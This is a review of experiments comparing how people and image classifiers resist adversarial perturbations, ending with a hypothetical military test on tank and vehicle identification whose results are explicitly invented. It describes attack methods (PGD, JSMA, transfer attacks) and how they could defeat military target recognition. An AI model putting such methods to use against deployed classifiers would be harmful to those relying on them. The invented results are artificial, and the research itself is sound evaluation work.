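A network can look much more robust than it is when tested with an attack transferred from another network. Perturbations computed for an ordinary network lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by about one percentage point, while a white-box attack lowered it by 37. People who lose only a point or two on images made to fool a network could have a similar hidden weakness.

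Testers could in principle search for images that fool a person without using gradients, by trying random changes to a picture and keeping those that cause errors, as Square Attack does with networks. But a search that needed 5,000 answers about one picture, at three seconds each, would take more than four hours, and the person would soon memorise the picture.

### What equal scores would mean

Suppose a classifier and a group of analysts each correctly name 80% of the same images, which were altered by an attack computed on the classifier. The classifier would have done well to match the analysts on images designed to defeat it. This would not show that the two are equally hard to fool, because nobody had tried to fool the analysts. They might also fail on different images, so the share that both name correctly could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

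The result also depends on the attacker's aim. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual aim by making large, obvious changes that keep the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave the right labels after the changes had turned the objects into coloured noise. A second network, used in place of human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the images, and a pilot test with five people also found a large gap. People would look far less robust than the network on a test set of such images.

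### Altered digits

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), published in 2015, finds the few pixels that push a network most strongly towards a chosen wrong answer and turns them fully white. On handwritten digits it succeeded 97.1% of the time, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. In the same study, 349 online participants judged whether each image they saw was a digit and, if so, which one.

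| Digits shown | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% |
| Up to about 14% of pixels changed | 90% |
| More than about 14% changed | 71% |

Nearly all the successful attacks stayed below the 14% mark, so people's accuracy fell by about five points on a kind of image that the network almost always got wrong. The designers concluded that people could not perceive the changes, but they had only asked people to name the digit, and a person can see stray white dots on a 4 and still read it as a 4.

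In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. They showed digits altered by JSMA to 300 online participants and digits altered by the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues to another 300. With no time limit, participants named single digits, judged whether two images showed the same digit, and rated how similar two images looked.

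| Task | JSMA | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Name an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Name an attacked digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Match an attacked digit to its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Tell an attacked digit from one of the machine's wrong class | 99.7% | 94.8% |

In the similarity task, participants gave lower ratings to JSMA digits that the attack had changed more. They had evidently noticed the changes, even though they still named the digits correctly.

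Harding and colleagues conclude that attacks with no particular wrong answer as their target, such as the one-step attack, interfere more with human perception than targeted attacks do. They also consider a simpler explanation, which is that the one-step attack changed the images more than five times as much in total. Its largest total change, 313.6, equals a shift of 0.4 of the brightness range in all 784 pixels. That shift per pixel is about 13 times the common budget of 8/255. The experiment had no control with random noise of the same strength, so the 15-point drop may only show that people have trouble reading digits through heavy noise.

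The experiment also gives no reason to think the earlier participants were unaffected. Harding and colleagues quote 95.3% as the earlier participants' score on attacked digits, but that was their score on unaltered digits.

### Cats and dogs in 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make a transferred attack work on people. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a first layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on details people would miss. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and the changes were visible.

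Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of black-and-white noise. The viewer then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons to say what the picture showed. The pairs of answers were cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. The attack always aimed at the other answer in the pair.

People saw the images only briefly because, with more time, they would have named nearly everything correctly, leaving few errors to measure. The short exposure also limited the feedback between brain areas that normally refines what a person sees. The networks had no such feedback, so this limit made the comparison more even.

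An attack might cause errors just by lowering the picture's quality. As a control, the experimenters flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version had the same strength and texture but no longer lined up with the object, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The table shows how many people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on each kind of comparison picture.

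| Pair | People tested | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than on flipped control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Some people did more than one pair. Accuracy was lower under the attack than with the flipped control in 61 of the 91 cases. If the attack had no effect, this would happen in about half of them.

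In another part of the experiment, both available answers were wrong. A viewer might see an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" but could answer only "cat" or "dog". People chose the targeted animal more often than chance, which blurring or noise alone would not explain. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third of answers.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimated the main effect of the attack as an increase in the error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). Their participant numbers match those of the 2018 experiment exactly, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same data, not a replication.

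The ten networks used to compute the attack got every attacked picture wrong, but they faced a white-box attack. The two test networks are a fairer comparison because, like people, they faced a transferred attack. It succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the pictures. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because both test networks had the same basic designs as networks in the set of ten, while a brain does not. But the gap between people and the test networks is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

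### What more viewing time changes

Elsayed and colleagues write that the attack generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. They offer little evidence for this beyond inviting readers to check the printed examples. They did follow up one spider picture, which four of six people had called a snake after a brief look, by surveying 13 people who could look for longer.

In a later test, Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at cats and dogs for as long as they liked. The error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the flipped control. Extra time therefore did not make people immune to a perturbation this strong, though the difference of 4.6 points is at the low end of the range for brief viewing. The attack may have worked partly by covering features that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the flipped version would have left visible.

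They then tried much weaker perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness levels. Across three experiments, more than a thousand people compared two versions of one picture, again without a time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, though the picture often showed something else. People chose the version that the networks rated as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

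This result shows that people are sensitive to faint adversarial patterns, but it does not measure a loss of accuracy, since the effect did not require anyone to mistake one thing for another. The perturbation influenced viewers' choices because the two pictures were otherwise nearly identical and gave them little other basis for choosing.

### Guessing what the machine sees

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict a machine's mistakes. They told online participants to "think like a machine" and choose the label a machine had given an image. Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", strange patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network labelled a bagel.

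Zhou and Firestone asked people to label images made to fool machines. Given the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels at once, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. When the question was just "What is this?", with no mention of machines, 90% did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify and misclassify images.

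The 74% is a share of answers, while the 88% and 90% are shares of people. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that someone could count as agreeing with the machine after matching it on only two of 48 images. About 45% of people answering at random would count as agreeing by this measure. They used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which people and the machine agreed.

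| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Digits altered by JSMA | 9 digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in the corner | Machine's label and a random one | 73% | 50% |
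| Objects with an adversarial texture | Machine's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance throughout, but in the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on as many as half of the images. In the digit experiment, participants were not allowed to choose the original digit. The 16% therefore reflects how they chose among wrong digits and is not evidence that the attack fooled them.

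Dujmović and colleagues then varied the answer options for ten of the fooling images, offering four labels for each. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature of the image, that fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the machine labelled a volcano, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

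The choice of images mattered just as much. When the test used the least convincing of five fooling images for each label, people agreed with the machine less often than expected by chance. For a new set of static-like images, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

The same observer's answers could support either side. For example, suppose 12 of the 48 labels, including the machine's, name something orange or curved, and the observer can rule out the other 36 but has to guess among those 12.

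| Labels offered | Agreement with the machine | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and one random label | 88% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 8% | 2% |
| Machine's label and three others from the 12 | 25% | 25% |

The observer sees the same thing in each case, so a forced choice can show that an image contains some clue to the machine's answer, but not that a person would see a volcano there. Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. Zhou and Firestone do not really claim otherwise, since they think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the objects. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda, the example in this debate that most resembles a PGD attack.

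The experiment with brief glimpses also has this problem. A viewer who thought an altered dog looked like a fox still had to call it a cat or a dog, so the error rate depended partly on which two answers were available. A military test with six response keys, one for each vehicle, has the same limitation, although six options leave more room for an unexpected answer.

Researchers cannot use extra networks as a substitute for human observers, because an image that fools many networks is not necessarily more likely to affect people. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. When people were offered similar-looking alternatives, they agreed with the networks less often than chance. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacked images on people, how unmodified the images looked to people was largely unrelated to how many of four networks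 they fooled.

### Photographs behind a mask

None of these experiments gave people and current networks the same recognition task under the same visible attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues came closer in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They laid a grid of semi-transparent hexagons over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and raised the opacity in steps to 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. Six people named 25 photographs at each level without a time limit. Five networks classified the whole set, choosing from the same ten classes.

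| Recogniser | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet50, trained on a similar mask | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

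Zimmerli and colleagues write that at the highest opacity even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people identified correctly. That figure matches the two best models' total error on the complete set, most of which people never saw. Supporting the statement as written would have required comparing the models' answers with people's image by image.

They also say people were more robust at every level, but three networks scored higher than people at opacity 64 and one did at 96. People led by six points at 128. That lead is uncertain because each level had 25 photographs, so a single one that nobody could recognise would lower people's score by four points.

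The comparison also left out the most robust networks in the study. In a separate test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same mask at opacity 128 overturned 60% of correct answers from DINOv2-B but only 18% from DINOv2-G, a much larger model in the same family. DINOv2-G might well have matched the six people. Across 36 models, after controlling for the correlation between model size and amount of training data, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of about 12.5 percentage points in attack success rate, while a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only half a point.

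Unlike PGD perturbations, which are computed from a network's gradients, the masks put the same pattern over every photograph. This makes the comparison between people and networks fairer, although the experimenters chose this pattern because it had impaired some of the networks the most. The result is better evidence about recognising partly hidden objects than about resisting an attacker who knows the classifier's weights.

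### From photographs to radar and thermal images

These experiments used digits, everyday photographs and artificial patterns, and none tested trained image analysts. The finding most likely to carry over to military targets is that an attack reduces the accuracy of the machine it was computed on far more than it reduces people's. The attack exploits the weights of a particular network, whether that network learned from photographs or radar echoes. There is less reason to expect human accuracy to fall by the same amount as in these experiments.

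People are much less accurate on some military images, even before any attack. Participants given enough time named nearly all the clean digits and photographs, while the professional radar analysts tested by Matzen and colleagues were right on 74.4% of their scenes. Elsayed and colleagues had to cut viewing time to 63 milliseconds to produce enough errors, but a faint radar target, or a tank seven pixels high in a thermal image, can cause errors without any time limit. An analyst who is already unsure may be easier to sway, much as people were when comparing two nearly identical pictures.

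However, a difficult image limits a person differently from a brief one. Matzen's analysts took 9.5 seconds per scene on average, about 150 times as long as people saw the cats and dogs. They could look again, compare parts of the image and change their minds. It is an open question whether a small perturbation would still affect them, and the photograph experiments give reasons to expect either answer.

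The effect on people probably also depends on whether they use the same cues as the network. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up some edges, strengthened others or changed textures. People use both edges and textures to recognise animals. Networks trained on MSTAR get part of their accuracy from the ground around the vehicle. An attack that alters this ground could fool the network but not an analyst who looks only at the vehicle, while one that adds a bright point to the hull might fool both.

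Training could make an analyst either more or less vulnerable to adversarial images. An expert may dismiss an odd reflection that would puzzle a beginner, but could be misled more than a beginner by a change to one of the few bright points that experts rely on.

Participants in the photograph experiments also saw the altered pixels directly, but a military display may hide part of an attack, or an analyst may reveal it by adjusting the contrast.

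Most of these experiments assume that the original label still applies after the attack. But perturbations computed on robust models sometimes change what people see. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), for example, people took a perturbed image of a house for a road.

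## When an attack changes what people see

An adversarial image is invalid if people no longer recognise it as the class named by its original label. If an attacked photograph of a horse looks like a dog to everyone, or like nothing in particular, the label "horse" no longer describes it fairly. Robustness benchmarks generally don't include a check for this. They rest on the assumption that a small enough perturbation budget keeps the label true, and any other answer is counted as an error.

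### Why 100% is the wrong yardstick

Suppose 8 of 100 attacked images of horses now look like dogs. A network that labels the images as people see them can score at most 92%, because all 100 are still scored against the label "horse". To score 100%, a network would have to label the eight apparent dogs as horses.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made the problem precise with an imaginary labelling oracle *O*. The oracle gives each image the label that people would give it, or no label if they can't name anything in it. For an image *x* with label *y*, the smallest change that makes people see another class has size

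ε\*(*x*) = min { ‖Δ‖ : *O*(*x* + Δ) is a class other than *y* }

Here Δ is the change and ‖Δ‖ is its size, measured the same way as the budget. If the budget exceeds ε\*(*x*), a network that answers *y* for every permitted version of the image must be wrong about at least one of them. The value of ε\* varies by image, and nobody can compute it without asking people. A fixed budget such as 8/255 may therefore be safe for one image and too large for another.

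They demonstrated this on handwritten digits, with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 of the brightness range. A program altered 100 digits, each towards the most similar training image of a different digit, and one team member altered 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the team member on 88%.

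Another team had proved that one network would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the change makes people see a different digit.

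Adversarial training made networks worse at following changes in what people saw. With a budget of 0.3, the program changed what people saw on 21 digits. An ordinary network gave the new label for a third of them, while a network adversarially trained at that budget gave it for none. Borji likewise found that adversarial training did not stop a network from confidently naming objects that had been reduced to coloured noise. The digit budgets are roughly ten times as large as 8/255, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary benchmarks.

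### Three people and 2,629 images

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best network is right on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack and wrong on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked images without a time limit and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the images.

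The team accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Many of these images had acquired features of birds, deer or dogs. The rest showed no clear object.

From these answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would be right on 90.46% of the whole attacked test set. The three people never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network had labelled correctly, so the estimate assumes that they would have got every one of them right. If *h* is the average number of correct answers on the other 2,629, then

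(7,371 + *h*) / 10,000 = 0.9046

which makes *h* about 1,675, or 64% of the images that people actually saw. GPT-4 was right on 44%. If people had in fact named 95% of the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 87%, so the 90.46% is an upper limit for these observers.

Some of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels square, and these were the ones that a very strong network had failed on. The three people also labelled the clean version of each image, and their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower. If that means percentage points, they were right on about 89% of the clean versions, and roughly 11 of their 36 points of error were not due to the attack. Ordinary misreadings would then explain about 3 of the 9.5 points by which the human estimate falls short of 100%. The split is also uncertain because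 each person saw the clean version straight after the attacked one, and their first answer may have influenced their second.

The team then rescored the network and the people without the 727 invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images left |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated average) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Both scores had to rise, because the network had been wrong on every image the team removed and the rule selected images that people had mostly got wrong too. The gap between the scores barely changed and is still about 17 points. Invalid images can therefore help explain why people score below 100%, but not why the network scores lower than people. Part of that gap exists because the attack was computed on the network, not on people.

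The rescoring also covers only one kind of invalid image. Some of the 7,371 images that nobody inspected may also look like something else to people, while the network kept giving the original label. The benchmark counts those answers as correct, although they are the same kind of mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found with digits.

Three observers are too few to establish the size of the effect, and all three came from the team that built the network. They knew the dataset and knew that the images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human accuracy of 90.46% is close to their predicted ceiling of about 90% for robust accuracy. The match is suggestive, but it may be partly luck, because the human figure would change with a different network or a different assumption about the unseen images.

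A small check of this kind is easy to include. Zimmerli and colleagues used their six observers partly to confirm that people could still recognise the objects behind the hexagon masks.

### Steering people towards a chosen class

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tried to change what people see. They altered photographs of animals by running PGD on four versions of the ResNet-50 network. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with budgets of 1, 3 and 10, measured as total change over the whole image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then 119 online participants saw the altered images for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine categories, including dog, bird, crab and insect.

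Perturbations computed on the ordinary network hardly affected people. When the perturbations were computed on the network trained with a budget of 3, and the total change was 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. As a control, the team blended photographs with pictures of the target animal within the same budget, which did not move people's answers above the baseline.

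A total change of 30 is well below the typical difference between two unrelated photographs of this size, which is about 130, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people recognising the object. But it still typically changes each value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255, whereas moving every value by 8 levels gives a total of only about 12. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to benchmarks with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255.

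The size of the change can't be the main reason for the effect, though. Elsayed and colleagues computed their attack on ordinary networks and allowed changes of up to 32 levels, but it raised people's error rate by only 4 to 9 points. Their task was also different, but Gaziv's experiment allows a direct comparison because it included an ordinary network tested with the same photographs, size limits and procedure.

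Gaziv and colleagues also tested the images on a second network with the same design and training as the first, so that the attack was a transferred one for the network as well as for people. People still needed a perturbation about twice as large as the second network did to make the same share of errors.

Whether the people in this experiment made mistakes is debatable. Gaziv and colleagues describe the result as a weakness in human vision, while Bartoldson and colleagues would call many such images invalid. One way to decide is to let people look for longer. If they then see the original animal, their quick answer was an error, but if they still see a crab, the picture has become one of a crab. In follow-up tests, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, and Bartoldson's observers could look for as long as they wanted. Both results favour the view that the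 attack had changed what the images show, although 800 milliseconds is a short look.

### Why robust networks produce more misleading images

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation that starts from a simple model with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong cue, which equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. It also has many weak cues, say 10,000, each of which leans towards the correct class by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

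A single weak cue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a scatter of only 0.01 and points to the correct class more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak cues. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 changes the average lean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on them wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer.

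In a photograph, the weak cues might be faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, which people ignore. The strong cues are closer to what people use, such as an animal's outline or the shape of its head. Adversarial training pushes a network towards the strong cues, so an attacker has to change them to fool it, and people notice the change because they depend on those cues too. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise to a person, whereas those of robust networks follow visible features of the object.

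Making a network more robust helps attacks made with it mislead people, but only up to a point. In Gaziv's experiment, attacks made with the network trained with a budget of 3 misled people far more than those made with the network trained with 1, but training with 10 brought no further gain. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a theory that fits this pattern. They divide an image into a signal, which determines the class, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the class. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely in the signal. Real networks can be too weakly robust to come close to this ideal, or so robust that they begin to ignore parts of the signal. Srinivas and colleagues measured the match with human perception by comparing gradients with those of image-generating models, so the theory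 has not been tested on people.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, add some indirect support. They used networks to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Perturbations computed on robust networks also changed other networks' predictions, in ways that made sense to a viewer, while those from ordinary networks mostly failed to transfer. Nobody scanned people looking at the altered pictures, so these were changes only in predicted brain responses.

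If the explanation is right, invalid images should make up a growing share of a network's remaining errors as networks improve. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes a lecture audience that mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain after an attack within 8/255 on an unusually robust combination of networks. But there were only two images, and people chose from a short list of classes, so this is little more than anecdotal evidence.

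The same note also describes invalid images caused by a coding error. An earlier attack on this defence had reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so perturbations of 8 levels added up to as many as 160. Testers might have caught the error at once if they had looked at the images.

### Robust networks can still disagree with people

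If robust networks recognised images the way people do, an army could expect their remaining mistakes to be ones that a human operator would understand. Reznik and colleagues tested this by looking for images that robust networks classify differently. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and searched the inputs of an image generator until two of the networks confidently assigned the same image to different classes. They used eight classes, including military plane, container ship, garbage truck and race car.

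This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image by choosing between the two networks' answers, with no time limit. The table shows how well different predictors matched individual participants' choices.

| Predictor | Agreement with participants |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
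| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other participants | 85.0–86.8% |

The networks' results in the first row have to average 50%, because the two answers on offer were always those of the two competing networks, so every choice agreed with one and contradicted the other. Results near 50% therefore don't mean that the networks were guessing. A network that saw as people do could still have scored about 86%, which would have lowered its rivals' scores. None did, even on the images where all ten participants agreed, so the first row shows that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others.

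The 17 other networks give a better idea of the typical distance from people, because the search did not target them. They agreed with participants 14 points less often than participants agreed with each other. Among them, the networks with higher accuracy under PGD were not significantly closer to people. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all of them were robust to some degree, so the experiment doesn't compare robust networks with ordinary ones.

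These results are compatible with Gaziv's. Adversarial training requires a network's answers to be stable only for images very close to real photographs. It can make the network rely on some of the cues that people use in those images, yet leave its answers unconstrained for pictures that resemble no training photograph. Reznik's generator produced pictures of the latter kind, many of them odd-looking. People could classify them consistently, but the networks gave conflicting answers.

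Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether networks that resemble human vision are harder to attack. They ran AutoAttack on 118 networks and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only at the smallest perturbation size. Some individual benchmarks, especially those on texture and shape, predicted robustness much better. The paper's conclusion describes these as tests of a preference for texture over shape, but three of the benchmarks it names reward a network for relying on shape when the two conflict.

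That study used budgets of at most one brightness level so that the networks' scores would spread out instead of collapsing to zero, and its findings may not hold at 4/255. Still, neither study supports using robustness as a substitute for measuring agreement with people, or the reverse, so a buyer who wants both has to test for each separately.

### A vehicle a few dozen pixels wide

Invalid images could be more common among military targets than among everyday photographs. This is an inference from the experiments above and from arithmetic, and it needs testing with trained observers.

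At 3.6 kilometres, the border camera that Perić and colleagues measured shows a 2.3-metre-high vehicle about 14 pixels tall. Each pixel covers about 16 centimetres, so a tank hull seen from the side is roughly 40 pixels long. An observer can tell a T-62 from a T-72 by counting the road wheels, since the T-62 has five on each side and the T-72 has six. Each wheel would be four or five pixels across. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken the wheels by 8 levels and brighten the gaps between them by 8, which erases any difference of up to 16 levels. In a faint thermal image, the difference may well be smaller than 16 levels.

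A limit on total change would allow even more damage to a small detail. The common CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 barely alters each pixel when the change is spread over the whole image, but it allows ten pixels to move by about 40 levels each. Tramèr and colleagues argue that any set of images with small objects will have this problem, because a small total change is enough to cover the object.

Military target classes are also more alike than those in the experiments. An attack has to alter much of a horse to turn it into a dog, whereas two types of tank may differ in only a few pixels. An attacked image could therefore still be valid for recognition, because everyone sees a tank, but not for identification, because nobody can tell which type it is. Scoring the network on the exact type would then count an error that no observer could have avoided.

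The effect on people may be smaller. An ordinary classifier may depend on the ground or on faint patterns across the hull, so an attack computed on it could leave unchanged the details people use, such as the wheels. The risk should be greatest when the attack is computed on a robust classifier that has learned to use the same details as people. The attack also can't disrupt human identification if observers can't tell the two tanks apart in the clean image.

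Whether to exclude invalid images from the score depends on its purpose. A comparison of classifiers with people should exclude them, or at least report them separately, because no recogniser can be blamed for missing a cue that the attack has removed. An army estimating its losses should include them, because an attack that makes both the software and the analyst mistake a T-72 for a T-62 has still succeeded. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that more robust networks could help attackers make such images, because perturbations computed on these networks are more likely to fool people as well.

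## Designing a fair test of people and machines under attack

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which trained observers and current classifiers identify targets in the same attacked military images. The test in this section is hypothetical, and its results are invented to show how testers would interpret them.

### Six vehicles and ten versions of each scene

The targets are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), two armoured carriers (BMP-2 and BTR-70), a howitzer (2S1) and a truck (ZIL-131). Testers collect 400 thermal scenes and 400 radar scenes. Each scene is a single image from a separate pass of the sensor, and there are several vehicles of each type.

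Twenty gunners name the thermal images and twenty imagery analysts name the radar images. They first practise on other pictures of the six vehicles until they name nearly all the close-range ones correctly. In the test, they have ten seconds per image and must press one of six keys. Testers choose distances at which people name about 80% of the clean images correctly, because if those images were very easy, a moderate attack might make people less certain without lowering their scores.

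Two classifiers choose among the same six answers. The "ordinary" one had normal training and the "robust" one had adversarial training. Neither was trained on images of the vehicles or places in the test.

| Version of the scene | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1 |
| Random noise that moves every pixel 16 levels up or down | 1 |
| PGD computed on the ordinary classifier, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels | 4 |
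| PGD computed on the robust classifier, with the same budgets | 4 |

Each observer sees each scene in only one version, because someone who saw a scene twice might identify the tank by remembering the hedge behind it. Observer 1 sees scene 1 clean, scene 2 with noise, and so on through the ten versions. Observer 2 starts one version further along. Ten observers together give one answer for every version of every scene, and twenty give two. Each observer labels 400 images, 40 of each version, in random order. The testers rotate the versions separately within each vehicle type, because otherwise one version might contain most of the trucks. The classifiers don't remember earlier images, so they can label all 4,000.

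The testers save every altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file and give the same file to people and classifiers. For the radar images, they also report how much each budget changes the echo power, because the change depends on the scaling.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| One recogniser on clean and noisy images | Harm from a poorer image |
| One recogniser on noise and on PGD, both at 16 levels | Harm from the arrangement of the changes |
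| The robust classifier on its own attack and on the other classifier's | The advantage of having its weights |
| People and the robust classifier on attacks computed on the ordinary classifier | Their resistance to the same transferred attack |
| People on the two classifiers' attacks | Whether attacks on a robust network mislead people more |

Random noise can't replace the attack in a test. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a 2019 call for research proposals from DARPA, the US defence research agency, excludes general robustness to noise on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance.

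Random noise is also an imperfect control, because PGD perturbations often have a smoother texture. Testers with enough observers could add another control that applies the same perturbation upside down, as Elsayed and colleagues did with images of cats and dogs.

### Accuracy at every budget

The table gives invented results for the thermal images.

| Recogniser and attack | No attack | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
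|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attack on ordinary classifier | 80% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| Robust classifier, attack on ordinary classifier | 86% | 86% | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| People, attack on robust classifier | 80% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| Robust classifier, attack on itself | 86% | 82% | 72.5% | 60% | 27% |
| Ordinary classifier, attack on itself | 93% | 38% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

On images made to fool the robust classifier, the classifier is more accurate than people at an attack budget of 2 levels and less accurate at 4. A tester could therefore favour either side by publishing results for only one of these budgets. The test should instead report accuracy at each budget as two curves, one for people and one for the classifier, using the same attacked images. The curves also show accuracy on clean images and the budget at which people overtake the classifier.

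The choice of attack matters as much as the budget. The robust classifier outperforms people at every budget when the attacker has only the ordinary classifier, but people do better from 4 levels upwards when the attack is computed on the robust one. The second result is more relevant to an army that expects the enemy to capture its software. Neither result shows how people would cope with an attack designed to fool people.

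Suppose that people score 78% on the noisy images. Noise then lowers their score by two points and the strongest attack on the ordinary classifier lowers it by three, so most of the loss from that attack may be due to the poorer image. The strongest attack on the robust classifier lowers their score by 12 points, ten more than noise of the same size.

### Relabelling the attacked images

Some of those 12 points may come from images that no longer show the original vehicle. To find these images, the testers recruit a panel of another 20 trained observers to label four versions of each scene: clean, noisy, and altered by the strongest attack on each of the two classifiers. Every member again sees each scene only once, so each of the 1,600 images gets five labels.

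The panel members don't know the original labels, which images have been altered or what the classifiers answered. They have no time limit and may answer "can't tell". An attacked image counts as invalid if most of the members who saw the clean version named it correctly but most of those who saw the attacked version did not. If most couldn't identify the clean version, the failure can't be attributed to the attack. When a scene is invalid at a budget of 16 levels, the testers show additional observers versions attacked with smaller budgets.

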